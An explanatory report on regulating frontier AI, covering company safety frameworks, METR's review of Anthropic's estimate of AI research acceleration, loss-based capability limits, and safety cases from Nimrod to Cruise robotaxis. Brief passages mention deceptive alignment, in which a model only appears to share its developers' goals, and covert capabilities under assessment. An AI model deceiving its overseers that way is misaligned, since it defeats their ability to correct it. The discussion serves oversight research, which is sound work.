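The code also has an exemption similar to the FDA's comparison with a predicate device. A company does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other feature that materially increases the risk. The reference model does not need to have gone through the code's full assessment if it was already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025. The exemption saves work on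 smaller models, but its safety depends on whether the benchmarks measure the dangerous capability.

### How specific are the companies' frameworks?

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what each framework commits the company to do. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported every score with quotations and reasons.

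In the revised version of the study, Anthropic has the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median is 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and describing how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
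| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a limit on risk and turning it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Assigning responsibility, audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, where a company can copy existing practices from other industries. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk is zero, and seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audits. The peer ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, which may depend more on methods that researchers are still developing.

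Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe", without conditions that an outsider could measure. Companies also keep discretion over major decisions by saying that they "may consider" pausing development, and they often don't make clear who has the final say. Several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them violating its own policy.

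The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Someone who thinks AI companies should keep their options open while the science develops might weight the criteria differently. But a court or regulator has to work with the written text, and its vagueness is a weakness for that purpose even if the company behaves well.

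The EU code addresses some of these gaps. A signatory must explain and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, assign responsibility for managing it, and keep a log of how and why it changes its framework. The log matters because the study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. But the public may see only a summary of the resulting documents.

### What an assessor with internal access can add

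Developers monitor the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

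Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its section on misaligned models, which might pursue goals that people did not intend, makes numbered claims such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It then gives the evidence and lists the argument's limitations. It also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent assessor because it is Anthropic's own model.

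The public version also stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

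METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, had access to the private version and to other internal data. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold at the time. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative for Anthropic to call the acceleration roughly two than less than two.

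The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, or how uncertain it was. METR estimated separately that by October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and a company that treats the threshold as a sharp line can stay below it by choosing one reasonable estimate over another.

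The word "expect" in the policy also matters, because a company that measures an acceleration just below two and rising has good reason to expect two. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

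METR (2026) had also found problems when it reviewed the earlier February report. It pointed out that surveys like Anthropic's tend to produce poorly calibrated answers, and it thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. An outsider could have noticed the second problem by reading the argument carefully, but METR found the August discrepancy only because it could compare the public wording with the private version.

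#### The terms of access

Internal access helps the public less if the assessor cannot publish what it finds. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate when the risk is a race to build more capable AI, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

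METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its terms had been weaker shortly before, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their entire review, though it made no redactions.

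The EU code gives some evaluators more protection. A company that gives outsiders access to a model after its release normally cannot delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This rule concerns tests of the model, and the code does not specifically require a company to let outsiders examine internal evidence about the speed of its research, so an assessment like METR's still depends on the company's cooperation.

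### Could one number set the limit?

Capability thresholds require good tests, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

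Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss on a test text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four possibilities each time. A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

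OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

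Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on 30 November supporting capability limits. A loss limit resembles the numerical performance target for a pedestrian detector, because anyone with the test result can see whether a model has crossed it. Deciding whether monitoring is good enough to continue would still require an argument.

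#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because it leaves out a later stage of training, the companies' figures are not comparable, and a limit on loss alone would push developers to rely more on that later stage.

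The later stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. It teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing working software. A limit based on loss alone would not distinguish between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

The figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own private code. This also means a company could change its result by changing the test. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.75 and the limit is 0.76. If the company replaced a tenth of the test with messier code on which the model's loss was 1.5, the average would rise to about 0.83, and the unchanged model would appear to be well short of the limit.

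A shared test held by an outside body would largely solve this problem. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay proposes outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. But even if the measurement were done honestly, reinforcement learning would remain unrestricted. Developers who could not improve pretraining would have more reason to work on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

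These objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed, but weaker against using it to decide when to test a model more thoroughly. The EU code already requires developers to choose "trigger points" for quick evaluations throughout a model's development, and suggests basing them on measures such as elapsed time or computing power. A fall in loss would suit this purpose well, because it is easy to measure and appears before reinforcement learning begins. Developers could use it to identify a new model that deserves closer attention, but not to determine whether that model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

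## How do safety arguments and checklists go wrong?

In 2005 the defence company BAE Systems and Britain's Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly.

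### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay, where a hot-air duct ignited it. Engineers had installed the duct in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

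BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case, a project team at the ministry finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames all three. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard, and did not disclose how many when it handed over the work. The ministry's team then classified the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

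The safety case also made false statements about the aircraft. These examples come from the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which the Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's aviation regulator, wrote to help others avoid the same mistakes.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
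| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They used it throughout the flight, to supply air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

If the leak rate applied to the whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. Any mechanic on the fleet could have corrected this figure. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

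Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time and the RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommends making them shorter, writing them in-house and involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The speech also lists common faults, such as giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

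### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, thinks safety arguments have a more basic problem than poor workmanship. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of Leveson's main charges is that such arguments encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe can stop after finding enough supporting evidence, whereas one who has to work out how it might crash has a reason to keep looking.

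Confirmation bias may also affect the assessor. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that regulators who read a safety case adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

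Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias matters but thinks a strong regulator is the remedy. Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator for a decade after Piper Alpha, says this is why the British and Australian systems emphasize rigorous challenge so heavily. Wilkinson also argues that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

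Leveson also compared safety cases with the way the US Navy manages its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that prescription works there because one organisation runs a few similar classes of boat, whereas many companies run offshore installations that are nearly all different. This difference is a good reason not to apply the Navy's rules to oil platforms, but it does not show that safety cases avoid bias.

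Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible objection. They reject the claim that developers only write safety cases at the end of development. Starting early helps because engineers who find a problem before the design is final can still change the design. But the engineers are still under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, so someone else has to look for reasons it might be wrong.

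### Did Cruise consider what happens after a collision?

A developer may also study a hazard carefully but end the analysis too early. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

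Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software did not detect that she was under the car. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise did not publish its full safety case, so outsiders cannot tell how the case dealt with the moments after a collision. It probably covered them, because pulling over was itself a safety measure, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. More likely, nobody adequately considered when pulling over could do harm. The month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after similar collisions.

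### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write safety arguments. It restricts the kinds of reasoning a developer can use, requires a search for reasons to doubt the argument, and tests whether the developer has resolved those doubts.

The method has five main inference rules, and each requires the developer to justify an extra claim, known as a side-claim.

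| Rule | What the developer does | Side-claim to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard | The parts cover the whole claim |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the released software with the tested version | The two are equivalent in the ways that matter |
| Concretion | Gives a vague word such as "safe" a precise meaning | The precise version captures what the vague one meant |
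| Calculation | Computes one value from others | The formula and its assumptions apply |
| Evidence incorporation | Moves from a measurement to a claim about the system | The measurement is reliable and bears on the claim |

Assurance 2.0 requires that, as far as possible, the claims and side-claims in each step guarantee its conclusion. Any doubt about the step then has to be stated as a doubt about a particular claim, rather than left as a vague doubt about whether the conclusion follows. For example, the developer of the stop-sign detector replaced three safety requirements with one average score. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would have needed a side-claim that any model with a good enough score meets all three requirements, and that claim is false.

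A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The developer records each defeater in the safety case and investigates it. If the doubt is unfounded, the developer explains why. Otherwise, the developer must change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The argument passes when no unresolved doubt could change the decision to accept the system.

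One way to look for defeaters is to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This answers Leveson's objection fairly directly, because it gives someone the job of finding fault.

#### A defeater that breaks an argument

Suppose a robotaxi company, invented for this example, argues as follows:

- **Claim 1:** After a collision, the car pulls over to the kerb and stops. It did so in all 500 simulated collisions.
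- **Claim 2:** A car at the kerb is less likely to be hit again than one stopped in traffic. Crash records support this.
- **Conclusion:** The car's response to a collision makes the risk of further injury as low as reasonably practicable.

Even if both claims are true and the evidence is sound, the conclusion does not follow. The defeater is that somebody may be trapped under the car. To reach the conclusion, the company needs a side-claim that pulling over will not injure anyone, and it has no evidence for that.

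More simulations of the same kind would not help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If none of the 500 simulations includes a person under the car, a car that would drag people passes as easily as one that would not. The ratio of the two likelihoods is then 1, so the tests do not support the side-claim.

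Now suppose the company runs 50 tests with a dummy under the car, and the car stays still in all of them. A car that would drag the dummy one time in ten would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 50. The result is therefore nearly 200 times more likely for a car that never drags the dummy, so 50 relevant tests give the company far more evidence than 500 irrelevant ones.

The company might change the software so that the car moves after a collision only if its sensors confirm that nobody is underneath. This adds another side-claim, that the sensors can detect a person under the car, and another possible defeater, that most of them point outwards. The company could add a sensor, or keep the car still until a person has looked. But a car that stays in traffic may be hit again, which is the danger that pulling over was meant to reduce. The company might accept that risk on slow city streets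 but not on motorways.

#### What the method cannot supply

A developer can resolve only the defeaters that somebody finds. If nobody at the company considers that a person could be under the car, the argument will pass. Writing a countercase makes it more likely that someone will find such a defeater, but its writers may share their colleagues' assumptions or their interest in launching on time.

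Assurance 2.0 also cannot make up for missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system and that engineers must also understand how it works inside. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand, such as runtime monitors.

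### Can a number measure confidence in an argument?

An assessor who has read a long safety case still has to decide whether it is good enough. Several researchers have proposed calculating the answer by having an analyst score each piece of evidence and using a formula to combine the scores into a level of confidence in the main claim.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Where possible, they tried to reproduce a technique's published example, then changed the example slightly to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

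One technique calculates how sufficient the evidence for the main claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that a system had dealt with 21 hazards.

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the evidence for safety |
|---|---|
| Reasonably good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.80 |
| Strong evidence that one hazard remains | 0.77 |
| The same bad evidence, but with 19 of the other hazards counted as one | 0.08 |

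The second result is wrong because good evidence about 20 hazards makes up for bad evidence about the other one. Working landing gear does not make a Nimrod safe if it has a fuel leak next to a hot duct. The third result shows that the score also depends on how the analyst divides up the hazards, even though the system and the evidence have not changed.

A second technique takes account of whether the developer has found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. An analyst with almost no confidence in the list could therefore still calculate high confidence in the system's safety.

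The evidence for the techniques was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and one technique's results differed from their judgements by about one step on a five-point scale. But the researchers apparently used the same judgements to set up the technique, so the agreement is weaker evidence that it works. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Neither study shows that systems with higher-scoring arguments have fewer accidents.

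Graydon and Holloway chose extreme cases, so their results do not show how often the techniques would fail in ordinary use. But an assessor needs to notice extreme cases, such as one uncontrolled hazard among many controlled ones. They conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong evidence that the techniques work. A score might still help an assessor decide which parts of an argument to examine first.

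### Safety cases for frontier models

AI researchers began writing sample safety cases for frontier models in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work uses the name and reputation of safety cases but leaves out much of the practice. Habli had earlier defended safety cases against the charge that developers write them only at the end, but he and his colleagues now make a similar charge against the frontier versions.

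Feakins and colleagues argue that most of these safety cases try to justify releasing a finished model, mainly by showing that tests did not find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want frontier developers to start the safety case before training and use it to guide decisions about data, training methods, release and monitoring.

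The example covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For weapons, the developer first notes that the training data contain dangerous information and that removing all of it is impractical. It then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another safeguard because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. It also records side effects, such as the model flattering users more, and someone at the company has to accept responsibility for them.

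Feakins and colleagues also criticise individual arguments. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Another influential paper counts only harms that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold, and who decides.

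#### How strong is the objection?

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some papers by the researchers they criticise discuss steps before release, and that the tests themselves are rigorous. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations during a model's development.

The comparison with engines is also limited because engineers know which design decisions make a turbine blade stronger, while AI developers often do not know which training decisions will make a model safe. A safety case that covered the whole lifecycle could therefore describe a lot of careful work without offering much proof that it was effective. Tests of the finished model may be the best evidence available, even if they are not good enough.

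A model's development can determine what its test results mean. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a safety test. If 900 of those requests were in its training data with the correct refusals, the result is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. An assessor who sees only the finished model and its score cannot know about this overlap. The strongest reason to cover development is therefore to make the later evidence easier to interpret.

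#### Safety cases or risk reports?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would prefer developers to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, whereas a risk report is an estimate of how dangerous it is. The difference matters if a company intends to release its model anyway. Employees who think the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe can say so in a risk report, but if they have to write a safety case, they will be under pressure to find an argument that the risk is low.

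Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people's beliefs less accurate) and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies to the frontier version, not the original method. The Nimrod safety case weakens this reply because it belonged to an established system and had the same fault.

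Renaming safety cases may not achieve much. Haddon-Cave recommended calling them "Risk Cases" to stop people assuming safety, but according to Feakins and colleagues the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Anthropic called its August 2026 document a risk report, but the public version did not include how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

A more important advantage of Greenblatt's proposal is that a company can publish an honest risk report even when the findings are bad. The proposal's weakness is that a risk estimate does not settle whether to release the model. A regulator could require companies always to publish a risk estimate, and also to provide a safety case if they want permission to proceed.

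### How checklists go wrong

Safety cases can turn into checklists. Tim Kelly, who co-wrote the 4+1 principles, warned about "prescriptive" safety cases, whose writers go through a standard clause by clause or reuse an old structure without considering the system at hand. The Military Aviation Authority advises reviewers to be concerned when every safety case in an industry starts to look the same.

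With prescriptive rules, box-ticking can affect a whole industry. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling because they had been trained to worry about too much water in part of the system. About half of the reactor's core melted.

The presidential inquiry found that the regulations had become so long and complicated that companies and regulators put immense effort into compliance and came to equate it with safety. The regulators had also focused more on large pipe breaks than on small leaks, which were more likely. Operators who had learned to follow rules then faced an accident that the rules did not properly cover. The inquiry concluded that rules alone could not make nuclear plants safe, not that the plants should have no rules.

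Rules can also become outdated. Graydon and Holloway note that rule-making was still too slow four decades after the Robens committee complained about it. An outdated rule may still be easy to satisfy after it has stopped being useful. For example, a neural network can meet code coverage targets with a single test.

A developer could replace a coverage measure with a better one if its purpose were clear. Rushby's *Safety Cases for Certification* points out that standards usually specify the evidence a developer must produce but don't state the underlying argument. Rushby asks whether MC/DC, the strictest of the common coverage measures, is supposed to show that the tests are good or that the requirements are. The answer affects what a machine learning developer should do instead, which might be to improve the tests with more varied images or the requirements with a clearer definition of a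 pedestrian.

Developers may also optimise for whatever the checklist measures. Regulators used to test diesel cars' emissions on rollers, with a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the test and use their full emissions controls only during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

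Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but machine learning developers can produce a similar result without intending to. If a rule requires a pedestrian detector to pass a test on a published set of images, developers will keep the changes that improve its results on those images, including some that make no difference on the road. The regulator can reduce this problem by keeping the images secret and replacing them regularly.

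### When the assessor cannot find the fault

Both arguments and checklists depend on an assessor who can recognise a bad answer. The assessor needs enough expertise to understand the system, access to the facts, and enough independence to object.

Kelly observed that organisations usually recognise that writing a safety case takes skill but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An assessor with little expertise can use a checklist to notice, for example, that a required test is missing, but can do very little with a complicated argument about a neural network except confirm that it has all the expected parts.

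Even an expert can't judge whether a system is safe without the facts. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise employees played officials a video of it but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired found that poor internet connections probably prevented some of the officials from seeing this in the video. METR discovered the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates only because the company let it read both.

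Independence is harder to judge, because an assessor can be formally independent and still fail to challenge anyone. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE but signed off reports it had not read. An employee of the developer, on the other hand, may be a demanding critic, as Ladkin argued in reply to Leveson's concern about regulators. American aviation authorities let some engineers at aircraft companies approve designs on their behalf, and Ladkin asked in 2014 why those engineers did not suffer badly from confirmation bias.

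Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing had not presented it as a complete function in the certification documents. American aircraft certification relies more on detailed requirements than on safety cases, but those requirements did not make up for the agency's limited knowledge of MCAS.

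Wilkinson suggests that British and Australian offshore regulators have been able to challenge companies partly because they have had higher status and salaries than American regulators. AI regulators will find this harder to match, because the people best able to question a frontier developer's argument can usually earn far more working for a frontier developer.

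## What evidence shows that either approach reduces harm?

Accidents such as the loss of the Nimrod show how a safety case can fail, but not how often safety cases fail or whether prescriptive rules would have prevented the same accidents. Researchers would have to compare outcomes under the two approaches to find out, and very few have tried.

In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether preferring goals or prescription has any empirical basis. They traced the preference to "worldviews", people's assumptions and expectations about regulation. For example, someone who expects companies to understand their products and act responsibly will probably favour goals. Rae and McDermid suggested how researchers might find evidence about such assumptions but reached no definitive conclusion about which worldview is right.

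### Expert judgement in place of data

Because systematic comparisons are scarce, Decker relied mainly on theory, case studies and discussions with regulators. The case studies suggest that the two approaches are hard to compare cleanly because most real rules are hybrids and because some companies took a move towards goals as a sign that enforcement would become laxer. If accidents rose after such a move, nobody could tell whether the goals had failed or companies had expected fewer penalties. Governments have still chosen between the approaches, and according to Decker, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has long preferred goal-based regulation wherever possible.

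In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, although regulators in most safety-critical industries rely on them. They see this as typical of safety science, in which researchers keep refining methods but seldom test them.

The evidence for technique tables is no better. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding safety engineering practice* that the objectives and techniques in IEC 61508 come from the judgement of committee members, not from an evaluation of data. Nobody has checked whether that judgement is correct, though it may well be.

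More recent evidence is mostly opinion. Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff (2025), in *Guided by principles or rules*, asked 29 safety professionals about 18 safety practices, framed as rules or as principles. They considered both kinds essential, and thought principles were harder to implement but more effective, especially in complex situations. The study did not measure accidents, and safety professionals may favour an approach that depends on their own judgement.

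### British platforms after Piper Alpha

Offshore oil may provide better evidence, because Britain's regulations requiring safety cases there took effect on a known date, in May 1993. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since then.

Such disasters were rare under the old rules too. Piper Alpha was the only one in the 26 years between the first British offshore gas production, in 1967, and the new regulations. If the old rules had stayed in place and such disasters had continued at an average rate of one every 26 years, the chance of none in the next 33.5 years would be e^(−33.5/26), or about 28%. This calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, although the number of platforms changed. Even so, it shows that luck could easily explain why there has been no such disaster since the rules changed.

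Oil and gas leaks are common enough to count, and operators now report far fewer than in the 1990s. But operators began reporting them consistently only in October 1992, about eight months before the regulations took effect, so there is almost no consistent earlier data for comparison.

The safety case also arrived alongside other reforms. The HSE took over from the Department of Energy in 1991. Regulations made in 1989 had already required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, a prescriptive measure. Managers who remembered 167 deaths may also have become more careful without any regulation. The British record is consistent with the view that safety cases help, but several other explanations fit it equally well.

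Comparing Britain with the United States, which relied more on prescriptive rules offshore, would not show which approach reduces harm, because the two countries also differ in their waters, their platforms and what they count as a reportable accident.

### Required plans for pollution and food safety

The best-designed outcome studies concern rules that require companies to write management plans. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, warns that people use labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently. According to The Regulatory Review, the report instead sorts rules by whether they specify means or ends, and whether they address one particular risk (micro) or a company's risks as a whole (macro).

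| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Micro-means | Fit a rail one metre high at the edge of the cliff |
| Micro-ends | Release no more than a set amount of a chemical |
| Macro-means | Write a plan for finding and reducing hazards |
| Macro-ends | Prevent serious accidents across the site |

A safety case requires both a hazard analysis and a demonstration of safety, whereas a management plan requires the hazard analysis but not the demonstration. Studies of management plans therefore test only half of what a safety case involves.

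Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in fourteen American states that required factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, but did not impose particular methods or limits. Using data on about 31,000 factories, Bennear compared changes in chemical releases between states with and without these laws. This design removes trends that affect every state. For example, if releases fell by 20% everywhere because of a recession, only a further fall in the states with planning laws would count as an effect of those laws.

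Releases fell by roughly 30% more at factories with a duty to plan, although the effect faded after about six years. This is evidence that making a company study its own hazards can reduce harm, at least for a while. But states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution, and the factories reported their own releases. The comparison is also between a planning law and no planning law, so it doesn't show whether a prescriptive law would have reduced releases more.

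The food safety evidence has a different limitation, because the regulator introduced two types of rule together. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write plans for controlling hazards at critical points in production, which is a macro-means rule. It also set limits on *Salmonella*, which is a micro-ends rule, and required plants to test for *E. coli* and write cleaning procedures. Over the next few years, the share of chicken carcasses that tested positive for *Salmonella* fell from about 20% to about 10%, but it is unclear which type of rule worked.

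### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Robotaxis provide better outcome data than most products that rely on machine learning, because American operators must report their crashes to the federal government. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that other operators do not publish this distance, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

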